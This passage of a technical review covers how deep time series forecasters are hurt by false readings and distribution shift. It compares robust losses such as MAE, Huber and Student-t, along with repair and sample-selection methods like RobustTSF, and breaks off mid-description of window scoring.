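# Anomalies and Distribution Shift in Deep Time Series Forecasting: How Models Fail and How Robustness Methods Compare

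## How deep forecasters are trained, and two ways the data can mislead them

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a factory's hourly electricity use or a currency's daily exchange rate. Time series forecasting predicts future values from past ones. Grid operators forecast demand to match supply to it, road authorities forecast congestion, and banks forecast prices and risk. Statisticians long used compact formulas that predict the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones. In roughly the last ten years, many researchers have turned to neural networks, which can also learn nonlinear relations between past and future and benefit from large collections of data. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work.

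Such a network learns only from recorded data, which can mislead it in two ways. Some values can be wrong because a sensor failed or a database stored a zero for a missing reading. The process that generates the values can also change after training, so that a relation the network learned from correct data no longer holds.

### From one long series to many training examples

A forecaster might be trained on three years of hourly readings from one electricity client. With a look-back window of L = 96, it receives 96 consecutive readings, or four days, and must predict the next H = 96, the horizon. To make training examples, a program slides a frame of L + H = 192 hours along the series, one hour at a time. At each position, the first 96 readings form an input x and the last 96 form its target y. A series of T readings yields T − L − H + 1 such pairs, and consecutive pairs share almost all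 their hours.

The network is then a function from L numbers to H numbers, with a large set of adjustable weights. Most current designs output all H values at once instead of predicting one step and feeding it back in. Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to reduce the average error over all pairs. Two measures of error dominate. With yₕ for the true value at step h of the horizon and ŷₕ for the forecast, they are:

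MSE = (1/H) · Σₕ (yₕ − ŷₕ)²

MAE = (1/H) · Σₕ |yₕ − ŷₕ|

Both serve as training losses and as test scores, and nothing obliges a researcher to use the same one for both jobs.

The field calls the network itself the backbone, since many robustness methods attach to it from outside. The main families are these:

- Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, read the window one step at a time and carry a memory forward.
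- State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a memory, but update it in a way that a computer can run in parallel.
- Convolutional networks, such as TCN, compute weighted sums over neighbouring time steps.
- Linear models and multilayer perceptrons map the whole window to the horizon directly; DLinear does it with one linear layer for the trend and one for the seasonal remainder.
- Transformers, such as PatchTST, cut the window into short patches and weigh every patch against every other.
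- Foundation models, such as Chronos and TimesFM, are large networks that their developers pretrain on many series and then apply to new ones without further training.

### Splits, scaling and the usual test sets

Researchers split each series in time order, using the earliest part for training, the next for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop) and the last for testing. A random split would put nearly identical windows, such as those that start an hour apart, on both sides. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) follows a common setup: 60, 20 and 20 percent for the ETT files, 70, 10 and 20 percent for other sets, a look-back window of 96, and horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks For Time-Series Forecasting* (Zucchi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 12, 4 and 4 months for ETT,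 the same proportions, which leaves the last few months of the two-year record unused.

Before training, the program also standardizes each series by subtracting the mean of the training part and dividing by that part's standard deviation. It uses the same two numbers to scale the validation and test parts. Researchers usually compute test scores on these scaled values, so the scores have no unit. For reference, a forecaster that always output the training mean would have an MSE of about 1 on test data with the same mean and spread as the training data.

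Five public collections supply most of the tests. *Dynamic TMoE* (2026), which proposes a forecaster for drifting data, uses all five.

| Test set | What it records | Series | Interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | consumption of individual clients | 321 | 1 hour | 2012–2014 |
| Traffic | road occupancy at sensors on San Francisco Bay Area highways | 862 | 1 hour | 2015–2016 |
| Weather | temperature, humidity, wind and other readings at a station in Jena, Germany | 21 | 10 minutes | 2020 |
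| Exchange | eight currencies against the US dollar | 8 | 1 day | 1990–2016 |
| ETT | oil temperature and six load measures at each of two Chinese transformers | 7 per transformer | 1 hour (ETTh1, ETTh2) or 15 minutes (ETTm1, ETTm2) | July 2016–July 2018 |

The five datasets differ in how much they change over time. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) uses ETT and Exchange but omits Traffic, Electricity and Weather, on the grounds that their strong daily and weekly rhythms make shift a smaller problem. *APT* (2025) divides the datasets the same way, based on an analysis of noise and missing data. A good score on Traffic is therefore weak evidence that a method handles shift well.

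The recordings also contain false values. In the source file of Electricity, clients who joined after 2011 have zeros for the time before they joined. The hour from 1 to 2 a.m. is zero for every client on the March day when the clocks change, and the same hour on the October day holds two hours of consumption. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the file, includes these details in its description but lists the data as having no missing values. Earlier records from the Jena station include wind speeds of −9999 metres per second, which a tutorial for the machine learning library TensorFlow replaces with zeros. Operational data can be even less clean. The weather benchmark in *Bi-level Heterogeneous Learning for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), from 15 ground stations, keeps every outlier and has a zero wherever a reading is missing.

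*Benchmarking M-LTSF* (2025) points out that the standard datasets lack documentation of noise, measurement error and sensor reliability, which makes it hard to tell a better algorithm from one that happens to suit the noise in the data. In many experiments on anomalies, researchers get around this by treating the recorded series as clean and adding faults of a known kind and number.

### Anomalies

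Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *RobustTSF*, define three kinds of fault to add. Let zₜ be the value that the normal process would have produced at time t. With probability 1 − η the record shows zₜ. With probability η, the anomaly rate, it shows one of the following instead:

- a constant anomaly, zₜ + c, with the same offset c every time, as from a sensor that reads too high in hot weather;
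- a missing anomaly, a fixed number c whatever zₜ was, as when a database stores 0 for a lost reading;
- a Gaussian anomaly, zₜ plus a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a large standard deviation.

In their experiments, on scaled data, the constant offset is 0.5, the replacement value is 0 and the Gaussian standard deviation is 2. Because 0 is the training mean after scaling, the injected missing anomaly replaces the true reading with an average one. This is milder than a zero in the raw file, such as Electricity's missing hour in March, which lies well below average for a client with steady consumption. Even so, missing anomalies did the most damage of the three types.

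These rules make each time step fail independently, so at low rates most faults are single points. Real faults often last longer. *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (2026) injects both kinds into electricity records: single missing, negative and spike values, and eight-hour blocks in which the meter shows zero, sticks at one value, or reads 100 times too high because of a unit error. Cheng and colleagues model runs with a second probability, φ. Once a value is false, the next is also false with probability φ and stays close to it. A run then lasts 1/(1 − φ) steps on average, or ten steps for φ = 0.9. They hold the chance of *entering* a run at 0.3, so with φ = 0.9 the share of false time steps settles at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent.

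How a false reading does harm depends on where it sits. In a training target, it makes the loss measure the forecast against a wrong answer, and the weights move towards that answer. In a training input, the answer is right but the network learns to derive it from wrong evidence. In an input at forecasting time, training is over and the weights may be excellent, but the output suffers because the input is false. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) deals with this last case, on ETTh1, Traffic, and records of air quality and of a wind turbine. (A false value can also sit in a test target. It then spoils the score and not the forecast, and Cheng and colleagues keep test targets clean for that reason.)

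Because training windows overlap, one bad reading appears in many of them. With L = H = 96, a training pair that starts at hour s has hours s to s + 95 as input and hours s + 96 to s + 191 as target. A false value at hour t is therefore in the input of the 96 pairs that start between t − 95 and t, and in the target of the 96 pairs that start between t − 191 and t − 96. It appears once at every position from the oldest input to the last forecast step. These 192 pairs are about 1 percent of the roughly 18,000 that one Electricity client supplies. A false value near either end of the series affects fewer pairs.

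If 1 percent of readings are false, independently of one another, the probability that a 192-hour frame is clean is 0.99¹⁹², or about 15 percent. At an anomaly rate of 10 percent, practically no clean frames remain. Discarding every window that contains a fault is impractical at such rates, which is why RobustTSF mainly checks for faults close to the target. Consecutive faults affect fewer pairs than scattered ones, because eight bad hours in a row affect 199 pairs, while eight isolated ones can affect 1,536.

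### Distribution shift

The other problem concerns correct data. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, distinguish three forms of shift.

Temporal shift means that later inputs have different statistics from the training inputs. For example, traffic on a road may grow each year as a suburb gains residents. Scaling by the training statistics does not help, because they are out of date. Suppose a sensor counted an average of 100 vehicles an hour in training, with a standard deviation of 10, and the average then climbs to 150. A typical scaled input is now 5, and the training data contained almost no examples near that value.

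Spatial shift means that new series differ from the ones in the training set. For example, a forecaster trained on rooftop solar panels may have to predict the output of a solar farm, where the daily curve has much the same shape but the scale is hundreds of times larger.

Conditional shift means that the same look-back window is followed by a different future. After a household replaces its gas boiler with a heat pump, its electricity use in a mild October week may look much as it did before, but the first cold week now brings a jump in consumption that did not occur in earlier autumns.

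The first two forms are changes in P(x), the distribution of inputs, and the third is a change in P(y | x), the distribution of futures given an input. Researchers in neighbouring fields call these covariate shift and concept drift. Berthelier and colleagues observe that a change in P(x) causes trouble on new data, while a change in P(y | x) also causes trouble in training, because identical inputs then have conflicting targets. A network trained on squared error will predict the average of the conflicting futures, which may resemble none of them. Rescaling each window by its own mean and standard deviation, as the popular method RevIN does, reduces the first two forms but not the third. The third form, conditional shift, also occurs outside the test sets that count as unstable. Berthelier and colleagues illustrate it with similar windows from a single Electricity client that continue in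 different ways.

### Ignore or follow

Anomalies and distribution shift both first appear as surprising values, but a forecaster should ignore a false reading and adapt to a lasting change.

Suppose a building has drawn about 100 kilowatts at noon for months, and today the meter reads 160. The meter may have failed, or a new tenant may have moved in. Tomorrow's forecast will be 60 kilowatts too high if the forecaster adjusts to a faulty reading, but if it ignores a real change, its forecasts will be 60 too low until it adapts. Let p be the probability that the change is real and lasting. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 100 + 60p, a compromise that is wrong in either case unless p is 0 or 1. A few more noon readings of 160 would make a brief glitch less likely, but a meter stuck at 160 would produce the same readings, and if there is a new tenant, the forecasts would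 already have been wrong for days.

Data checks have the same difficulty. The building-meter study applies twenty, including a comparison of each reading with the median of the preceding 168 hours and a test for level or unit shifts, and a real jump in demand could trigger either. Deciding such cases well can take expert judgment. For *Weather2K* (2023), a dataset from Chinese ground weather stations, the compilers could find placeholder values, such as 999,999 for visibility, by rule, but they consulted three meteorologists on whether each remaining odd reading was a recording error or a genuine extreme. A forecaster in operation usually has only the look-back window as evidence, and a rule that discounts surprising values there will also delay its response to a real change.

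## Training with absolute error instead of squared error

The easiest way to make a forecaster less sensitive to false values is to train it on mean absolute error (MAE) instead of mean squared error (MSE). The network, data and training time stay the same, but how strongly each target influences the weights changes. Under squared error, this influence is proportional to the error, so a target 10 units from the forecast has ten times as much influence as one that is 1 unit away. Under absolute error, both targets have the same influence.

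### Mean and median

Training windows that look alike still have different targets y. If the network outputs the same forecast q for all of them, the expected squared error E(q − y)² has the derivative 2(q − E y), which is zero when q is the mean of the targets. The expected absolute error E|q − y| has the derivative P(y < q) − P(y > q), which is zero when q is the median, with equally many targets below and above it. MSE training therefore moves forecasts towards the mean of the possible futures, and MAE training moves them towards the median.

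Suppose the clean targets are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 30 percent of them are shifted by +10. The mean moves to 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, where there are hardly any clean or false targets. Practically all the false targets lie above the median m, so the lower half of the data comes from the clean 70 percent. This gives 0.7 · Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution below m, so m ≈ 0.57. A shift of +1,000 would move the mean to 300 but leave the median at 0.57. The median still depends on the anomaly rate. It moves by 0.14 at 10 percent and by 0.97 at 40 percent, and at 50 percent or more, a large enough shift can move it any distance.

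With a shift of 0.5, the mean and the median both move by about 0.15, so MAE loses nearly all of its advantage. The false targets then lie among the clean ones, and the median, which depends only on how many targets fall on each side of it, does little to separate the two.

The median is also less precise than the mean when the data are clean and normally distributed. Both losses then have the same optimal prediction, but the sample median has about 1.57 times the variance of the sample mean, so MAE training needs roughly 57 percent more data for the same precision.

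### When false targets leave the best forecaster unchanged

Cheng and colleagues derive a condition under which contaminated targets do no harm at all. They assume clean inputs, and replace each target y by a false value yᴬ with probability η. Their first theorem, for constant and missing anomalies, requires a loss ℓ for which

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x), yᴬ) = Cₓ,

where Cₓ may differ between inputs but must not depend on the forecaster f. If this holds and η is below 0.5, training on the contaminated targets has the same minimiser as training on the clean ones.

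The proof takes three lines. Write R(f) for the expected loss on clean targets. The expected loss on contaminated targets is

(1 − η) · E ℓ(f(x), y) + η · E ℓ(f(x), yᴬ)

= (1 − η) · R(f) + η · (E Cₓ − R(f))

= (1 − 2η) · R(f) + η · E Cₓ.

The last term is the same for every forecaster, and 1 − 2η is positive, so any f that minimises R(f) also minimises the whole expression. If η were above 0.5, the factor would be negative, and training would favour the forecasters with the largest clean loss.

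Absolute error meets the condition when the forecast q lies between y and yᴬ. Moving q towards one of them moves it the same distance away from the other, so the two errors add up to |y − yᴬ|. The two squared errors add up to a constant plus 2(q − c)², where c is the midpoint between y and yᴬ, so their sum gets smaller as q gets closer to the midpoint.

Outside that interval the condition fails for MAE too, because the sum of the two absolute errors grows by 2 for every unit that q moves away. This is harmless if the input fixes the target exactly, since the contaminated loss (1 − η)|q − y| + η|q − yᴬ| still has its minimum at y. But real futures vary even when the input is the same. In the example with the shift of +10, a forecast of 0 lies below half of the clean targets and also below the false versions of those targets. Raising the forecast reduces both errors for that half, so the false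 targets still move the median from 0 to 0.57, although absolute error limits the damage.

The difference between the losses is clearest with missing anomalies, where values are recorded as 0. Suppose the futures that follow a window centre on 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 30 percent of them are recorded as 0 instead. The mean, which squared error targets, falls to 1.4, while the median, which absolute error targets, falls only to about 1.83. Squared error therefore moves the forecast 30 percent of the way to zero, which distorts the highest peaks and deepest troughs most. A constant offset of 0.5 in the same share of records would move the mean by 0.15 at every level of the series.

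Cheng and colleagues also show that any loss satisfies the condition once it is divided by Cₓ. They concede that Cₓ is hard to estimate in practice. Computing it exactly requires both the clean and the false version of a target, and if the clean version were available, the model could be trained on it directly.

A second theorem covers Gaussian anomalies. The false values scatter symmetrically around y, so their mean and median both equal y, and f(x) = y minimises either loss. The theorem again assumes that the input determines the target. Without this assumption, the result still holds for squared error, because zero-mean noise doesn't change the mean. It can fail for absolute error if the possible futures are skewed, because adding noise to some of them can shift their median.

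Both theorems also assume unlimited data. With a finite training set, Gaussian anomalies harm training with squared error much more than training with absolute error. One-step forecasts for clean Traffic data have an error variance of about 0.11. Adding noise with standard deviation 2 to 30 percent of the targets raises this to 0.11 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.31, which makes the variance of a mean estimated from the same number of targets twelve times as large. For roughly normal errors, the same noise less than doubles the variance of the median.

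Finally, faults must occur in the target independently of the input, or MAE may lose its robustness, as Cheng and colleagues note. A meter that fails mainly on hot afternoons could have an overall anomaly rate of 5 percent and still give false targets for most of the input windows that lead up to a hot afternoon, so the median target for those windows would be false.

### Tests with added anomalies

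Cheng and colleagues tested the two losses on a small LSTM, with two recurrent layers of ten units, that predicts the next value from the last 16. In one experiment they contaminated only the targets, as in the theorems. In their main comparison they contaminated the whole training series, both inputs and targets. The table gives the test MAE on clean data for the highest anomaly rate in each experiment. Without added anomalies, the test MAE on Electricity is 0.187 with MSE training and 0.182 with MAE training. On Traffic it is 0.196 and 0.194.

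| Test set | Anomaly | Targets only, η = 0.2: MSE training | Targets only, η = 0.2: MAE training | Inputs and targets, η = 0.3: MSE training | Inputs and targets, η = 0.3: MAE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | constant | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.239 | 0.206 |
| Electricity | missing | 0.217 | 0.195 | 0.305 | 0.225 |
| Electricity | Gaussian | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.227 | 0.210 |
| Traffic | constant | 0.222 | 0.199 | 0.233 | 0.231 |
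| Traffic | missing | 0.302 | 0.210 | 0.446 | 0.295 |
| Traffic | Gaussian | 0.214 | 0.206 | 0.292 | 0.233 |

When only the targets are contaminated, the results follow the theory fairly well. MAE training does better than MSE training in every row, by a wide margin for missing anomalies and by very little for Gaussian ones. Its accuracy falls somewhat as the anomaly rate rises, which the median argument predicts.

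The main comparison gives more mixed results. On Traffic with 30 percent missing values, the test error is 0.446 after MSE training and 0.295 after MAE training, the largest gap in the table. With constant anomalies on the same data, the two losses perform almost equally, and the MSE-trained network has a slightly lower test MSE (0.129 against 0.136). The constant offset in these experiments is only 0.5, so a small difference is unsurprising.

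With 30 percent Gaussian anomalies on Traffic, MAE training has a lower error than MSE training (0.233 versus 0.292), although the second theorem covers both losses. The finite training set probably explains part of this gap, and the contaminated inputs, which the theorem leaves out, may explain the rest. The two experiments also differ in anomaly rate, so they cannot separate the causes. On Electricity, the Gaussian result is not stable. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the main comparison three times on that dataset, MSE training averaged 0.192 at a rate of 30 percent, well below the 0.227 in the table and lower than the 0.210 for MAE training. The repeat confirmed the advantage of MAE for constant and missing anomalies. I would put most weight on the missing-value results.

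All these scores come from the best of 30 training epochs, picked on the clean test set, which an operator with contaminated data could not do. After the last epoch, MSE training has the lower error on Electricity with 10 percent constant anomalies, at 0.219 compared with 0.223 for MAE training, reversing the order. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues picked the epoch on contaminated validation data. For MAE training on Electricity with 30 percent constant anomalies, this raised the error from 0.222 to 0.252, an increase about as large as the difference between the two losses in the same row of the table.

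The advantage also shrinks at longer horizons. With 12 input values and a horizon of 12 steps on Electricity, results with the two losses differ by at most 0.004 in five of six settings. The exception is again 30 percent missing values, where MSE training gives 0.595 and MAE training gives 0.572. Possible future values are more spread out at longer horizons, so an offset of 0.5 stands out less.

Long runs of false values produce the opposite result. When Gaussian faults persist with probability φ = 0.9, about 75 percent of time steps are false. In this case, the error on Electricity is 0.479 with MSE training and 0.206 with MAE training. Neither theorem covers this case, because a false target in a run stays close to the preceding false reading, which is part of the input.

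### Why the loss does not repair the inputs

A loss compares the forecast with the target and does not account for whether the input was correct. Suppose a forecaster with a single weight b predicts b · x from the current value x, and the next value always equals the current one, so the correct weight is 1. For one training pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to b is the derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast, multiplied by the recorded input. Absolute error limits that derivative to ±1, but a false reading can be as large as the fault, so the gradient can still be large.

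Suppose the true inputs are standard normal, a share η of them has added Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and every target is clean. Squared error then gives b = 1/(1 + ηs²), which is 0.45 for η = 0.3 and s = 2. Absolute error keeps b = 1 as long as η is below 1/(1 + s). This threshold is one noisy input in three for s = 2, but only one in eleven for s = 10. The protection therefore weakens as faults in the inputs grow, whereas a median of targets stops moving once the faults are large. If the future also varies for a given input, b starts to fall before η reaches the threshold.

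A deep network is more flexible and can learn to discount readings that look impossible, but it must learn this from the data. When Cheng and colleagues trained with MAE on clean targets and put false values near the end of each input, the error on Traffic rose from 0.194 to as much as 0.251. Their full method, RobustTSF, therefore combines MAE with a rule for leaving out input windows that have false values near the end.

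### Huber loss and recent comparisons

The Huber loss is a compromise between the two. For an error r and a threshold δ it equals

½r² if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − ½δ) otherwise.

The gradient of the Huber loss grows in proportion to the error up to a threshold δ, and its magnitude stays at δ for larger errors. A very large threshold gives squared error, and a very small one behaves like absolute error. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends a threshold of a few times the noise scale. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the Huber loss for point forecasts because it is smoother than absolute error and easier to optimise.

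In the example with 30 percent of targets shifted by +10, the Huber loss with δ = 1 moves the forecast by about 0.66, close to the median's 0.57. On clean normal data, its estimate has about 11 percent more variance than the mean, compared with 57 percent for the median. If δ suits the spread of the data, the Huber loss keeps most of the median's robustness and recovers most of the precision that the median loses.

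Several recent forecasting models use Huber loss. *MoHETS* (2026), which sends each piece of input to a few of its many small expert networks, uses Huber as its main loss so that gradients from a few spikes do not cause the experts to collapse. *One Step Closer to Ground Truth* (2026) compared Huber with MSE for forecasting residuals, and Huber matched or beat MSE in every comparison. Its advantage was substantial on Electricity and Weather in raw units. Raw units give the largest series the most weight, so a few big clients could account for much of the gap on Electricity.

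MAE can help even without added anomalies. *RI-Loss* (2025) trained five backbones on ETTh2 at four horizons, and MAE training had the lower test MSE in all 20 cases. The size of the gain varied a great deal:

| Backbone | Horizon | Test MSE after MSE training | Test MSE after MAE training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 96 | 3.340 | 2.444 |
| DLinear | 96 | 0.297 | 0.279 |
| DLinear | 720 | 0.696 | 0.590 |
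| iTransformer | 96 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| RAFT | 720 | 0.434 | 0.422 |

For iTransformer, a Transformer that treats each series as one unit, the gain is 1 percent or less at every horizon. The paper proposes adding a term to MSE that rewards statistical dependence between the forecast errors and random noise. This loss beats plain MAE in 17 of the 20 cases, mostly by a small margin, so simply switching from MSE to MAE achieves much of the same improvement. All 20 cases come from one dataset.

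*Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers* (2026) proposes two smooth approximations to MAE, which beat Huber and another smooth loss, Log-Cosh, on five contaminated regression benchmarks, none of them forecasting tasks. It also argues that Huber does not converge to MAE for large errors, but with δ = 1 the two differ there only by a constant, which does not affect the gradient.

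### The cost when peaks are real

Suppose a factory draws 100 kilowatts on 80% of days and 200 on the rest, and nothing in the look-back window indicates which kind of day comes next. A forecaster trained with MAE predicts the median, 100, every day and misses every peak. Training with MSE instead leads it to predict the mean, 120, which is wrong every day but adds up to the right total. Absolute error limits the influence of rare extreme values whether they are real or erroneous.

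A lasting change late in the training data poses the same problem. Suppose the level rises by 10 for the last 30 percent of the record, and the input windows look the same before and after. A model trained with MAE will keep forecasting near the old level, although all future targets will be at the new one. Training with MSE raises the forecast by only 3 units, so it also falls well short of the new level.

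*TailedTS* (2026) measures this trade-off on data with many extreme values. Chen, Ding and colleagues fitted linear autoregressions, which are weighted sums of past values, to hourly Wikipedia page views and to four standard datasets. For Wikipedia, they trained on 1 to 17 January 2024 and tested on 25 to 31 January. The table shows the RMSE, the square root of the MSE, in raw units.

| Data | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Huber loss |
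|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 100 to 999 views a month | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| Wikipedia, 1,000 to 9,999 views | 37.06 | 10.91 | 10.35 |
| Wikipedia, 10,000 to 99,999 views | 1163.08 | 142.44 | 139.87 |
| Electricity | 230.76 | 220.22 | 220.34 |
| Traffic | 0.0168 | 0.0179 | 0.0175 |
| Air quality | 11.35 | 10.64 | 10.63 |
| Weather | 4.079 | 4.253 | 4.108 |

On the busiest Wikipedia pages, squared loss has eight times the error of absolute loss, even by a squared measure. Least squares minimizes squared error on the training data, so the weights it fitted to the early January spikes must have failed to generalize to the test week. On Traffic and Weather, absolute loss has a higher RMSE than squared loss, by 6.5 and 4.3 percent respectively. Huber loss falls between the two on these two datasets and does better than either on the quietest Wikipedia pages.

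Chen and colleagues emphasize percentage error more, and it is also lower with absolute loss on Traffic (0.308 against 0.377) and Weather (0.450 against 0.589). Percentage error favours low forecasts because, for positive values, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 percent, while one that is too high can miss by more. Where large values are rare, the median lies below the mean, so this bias favours forecasts of the median.

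A user who needs to forecast peaks can train for a higher quantile instead. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, weights each unit of error by τ when the forecast is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. The forecast that minimises it is the value below which a share τ of possible outcomes fall. With τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error. With τ = 0.9, it yields a forecast that demand should exceed only one time in ten. However, high quantiles lack the median's protection against false targets. In the example with 30 percent of targets shifted by +10, the 90 percent quantile moves from 1.28 to about 10.4, into the middle of the false values.

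### Heavy-tailed likelihoods

Many forecasters output a probability distribution and train by maximising the likelihood of the true values. With a normal distribution of fixed width, this is the same as minimising squared error. A Student-t distribution gives extreme values more probability, and a smaller ν, its degrees of freedom, makes the tails heavier. At unit scale, an error r produces a gradient of size (ν + 1)r/(ν + r²) with respect to the prediction. For ν = 5, the gradient is 1 at an error of 1, peaks at about 1.34 near 2.2, and falls to 0.57 at 10 and 0.06 at 100. A wildly false target therefore has almost no influence on training, much as if it had been masked out of the loss.

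The foundation model Toto (*This Time is Different*, 2025) combines a mixture of Student-t distributions with a separate robust loss on the point forecast. Adding the point loss significantly improved point accuracy without making the probabilistic forecasts worse. *DeepLévy* (2026) uses mixtures of stable distributions, whose tails can be even heavier. These mixtures have intractable likelihoods, so it fits them through their characteristic functions, a kind of Fourier transform. On financial and epidemic data, it estimated the risk of extreme values much better and stayed competitive in overall accuracy, but it needs larger training batches than likelihood-based methods.

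A heavy-tailed likelihood can make results worse when the data does not have heavy tails. *Mask2Cause* (2026) trained a network to recover which of ten simulated series influence which others. This task differs from forecasting but uses the same likelihoods. With Student-t noise, the Student-t likelihood raised the F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of the links found, from 0.495 to 0.815. With normal noise, it lowered the score from 0.970 to 0.539. The paper suggests switching to the heavier-tailed likelihood only when the data has high kurtosis, meaning frequent extreme values.

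A Student-t likelihood can also fail on the outliers it is meant to absorb. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) studies a model that assigns each new observation to one of several hidden states, each with its own Student-t distribution. Far from the centre, the log-likelihood falls by about (ν + 1) times the logarithm of the distance. If two states have different values of ν, the gap between their log-likelihoods grows without limit as the outlier grows. One extreme enough reading can therefore push the model into the state with the heavier tails, no matter how well another state fitted the earlier data.

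## Leaving out training windows with contaminated inputs

Training with MAE limits the damage from false targets but gives little protection against false readings in the look-back window. An operator can try to repair those readings before training. Cheng and colleagues' full method, RobustTSF, instead leaves out the windows that look least reliable and trains on the rest with MAE.

### Detect, replace and retrain

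Repair goes back to Connor, Martin and Atlas (1994), in *Recurrent neural networks and robust time series prediction*. In the form that later papers use, it has four steps:

1. Train a forecaster on the contaminated series.
2. Predict every time step from the steps before it, and flag those where the recorded value differs from the prediction by more than a threshold δ.
3. Replace the flagged values with the predictions.
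4. Train a new forecaster on the repaired series.

The original filter was softer and could partly accept a doubtful reading. Connor and colleagues found that it automatically removed holiday outliers from electricity demand data for Puget Power, a Seattle-area utility, and that networks trained on the filtered data predicted better. But the holiday readings were correct, and removing them leaves a network fewer examples of holidays to learn from. The filter in a later paper on the same utility, *A robust neural network filter for electricity demand prediction* (1996), also removed level shifts, which a forecaster may need to follow.

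The first forecaster is trained on the same faults it is meant to detect. In the earlier example, the futures centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 30 percent of them are recorded as 0. A forecaster trained with squared error predicts 1.4, so it misses a false zero by 1.4 and a typical correct reading by 0.6. With δ = 0.5, the filter catches every zero but also flags about 63 percent of the correct readings and lowers them to 1.4. With δ = 0.9, it still catches every zero and flags only 16 percent of the correct readings. Catching constant offsets of 0.5 requires a lower threshold, because even with an accurate forecaster, δ = 0.9 misses nearly all of them and δ = 0.5 misses about half.

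Cheng and colleagues found the same dependence in the Electricity dataset. The threshold made little difference for Gaussian anomalies, where 0.7 was slightly better than the other values, but it mattered a great deal for missing anomalies, where 0.9 was best. Their main comparison used whichever threshold of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 worked best for each anomaly type. An operator could not choose the threshold that way, but the list also omits 0.9, the best value for missing anomalies.

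*Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020) describes an online variant at Amazon, which forecasts what share of scheduled hours warehouse staff will work. Each week the system compares the new attendance figures with the previous week's forecast. If the difference exceeds a threshold set by hand, the system marks the figure as missing. The forecaster, a recurrent network called DeepAR, then fills in its own prediction and leaves that step out of the loss. In a single incident on a single series, a warehouse closed for a week and the resulting run of zeros pushed the MAE to 0.19, which the filter brought down to 0.04.

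The Amazon filter cannot distinguish a fault from a lasting change. If it removed the readings after a lasting change, the forecaster would never learn the new level. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues therefore stop filtering when an apparent anomaly lasts too long, and staff flag the rare long closures by hand.

### Selecting training pairs by their loss

Another approach drops suspicious training pairs instead of repairing values. It comes from image classification, where networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples before they memorise wrong labels, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. Wenkai Li and colleagues applied the idea to anomaly detection in 2022. In the version Cheng and colleagues test, the network trains for three epochs, and the program then keeps a share 1 − η of all pairs, choosing those whose loss was low and steady. Here η is the anomaly rate, which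 the operator must know.

In forecasting, a high loss can come from a false target, a false input or a future that was hard to predict. *Angel or Devil* (2024) describes a similar problem in anomaly detection, where methods based on the loss struggle to separate hard but normal samples from contaminated ones. In forecasting, the number of false inputs makes the problem worse. With 16 inputs, one target and η = 0.3, 70 percent of pairs have a clean target, but only 0.7¹⁷, or 0.2 percent, are clean throughout, so nearly every pair that the method keeps still has false inputs.

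On Exchange with 30 percent constant anomalies, small-loss selection had a test MAE of 0.228, compared with 0.131 for plain MAE training. Exchange rates drift, and training pairs from periods with unusual levels probably have a high loss at first. Dropping those pairs would leave the network with too little training at those levels.

### Where in the window a fault does harm

Cheng and colleagues based RobustTSF on an experiment testing how the position of false values in the look-back window affects forecasts. They kept all targets clean, put the false values at the front, middle or back of the window, and trained an LSTM with MAE loss to predict the next value. The table shows some of the test MAEs for an anomaly rate of 20 percent.

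| Test set | Anomaly | None | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | constant | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.219 |
| Electricity | missing | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.223 |
| Traffic | constant | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.236 |
| Traffic | Gaussian | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.212 | 0.226 |
| ETTh1 | missing | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.058 |
| Exchange | constant | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
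| Exchange | missing | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.214 |

On Electricity, constant anomalies at the start of the window have no measurable effect, while the same number at the end raise the error by 20 percent. On Exchange, missing values at the end of the window more than quadruple the error. Exchange rates change little from day to day, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the last reading, and replacing it with a zero removes most of the useful information.

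It is less clear how far this applies to other set-ups. The one-step tests on Electricity and Traffic use 16 hourly readings, which do not include the same hour of the previous day. In a 96-hour window, the reading 24 hours before the target could matter as much as the last one. The last reading should also matter less when forecasting many hours ahead.

### How RobustTSF scores a window

RobustTSF first fits a smooth curve s, the trend, to the whole recorded series z̃. The trend minimises

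Σₜ |z̃ₜ − sₜ| + λ · Σₜ |sₜ₋₁ − 2sₜ + sₜ₊₁|.

The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises bends, since sₜ₋₁ − 2sₜ + sₜ₊₁ is zero wherever the curve is straight. Standard trend filtering squares the distances in the first sum, but Cheng and colleagues use absolute values so that one extreme reading cannot pull the curve towards it. They set λ to 0.3.

The program then cuts the series and the trend into windows and gives each window x of length L an anomaly score,

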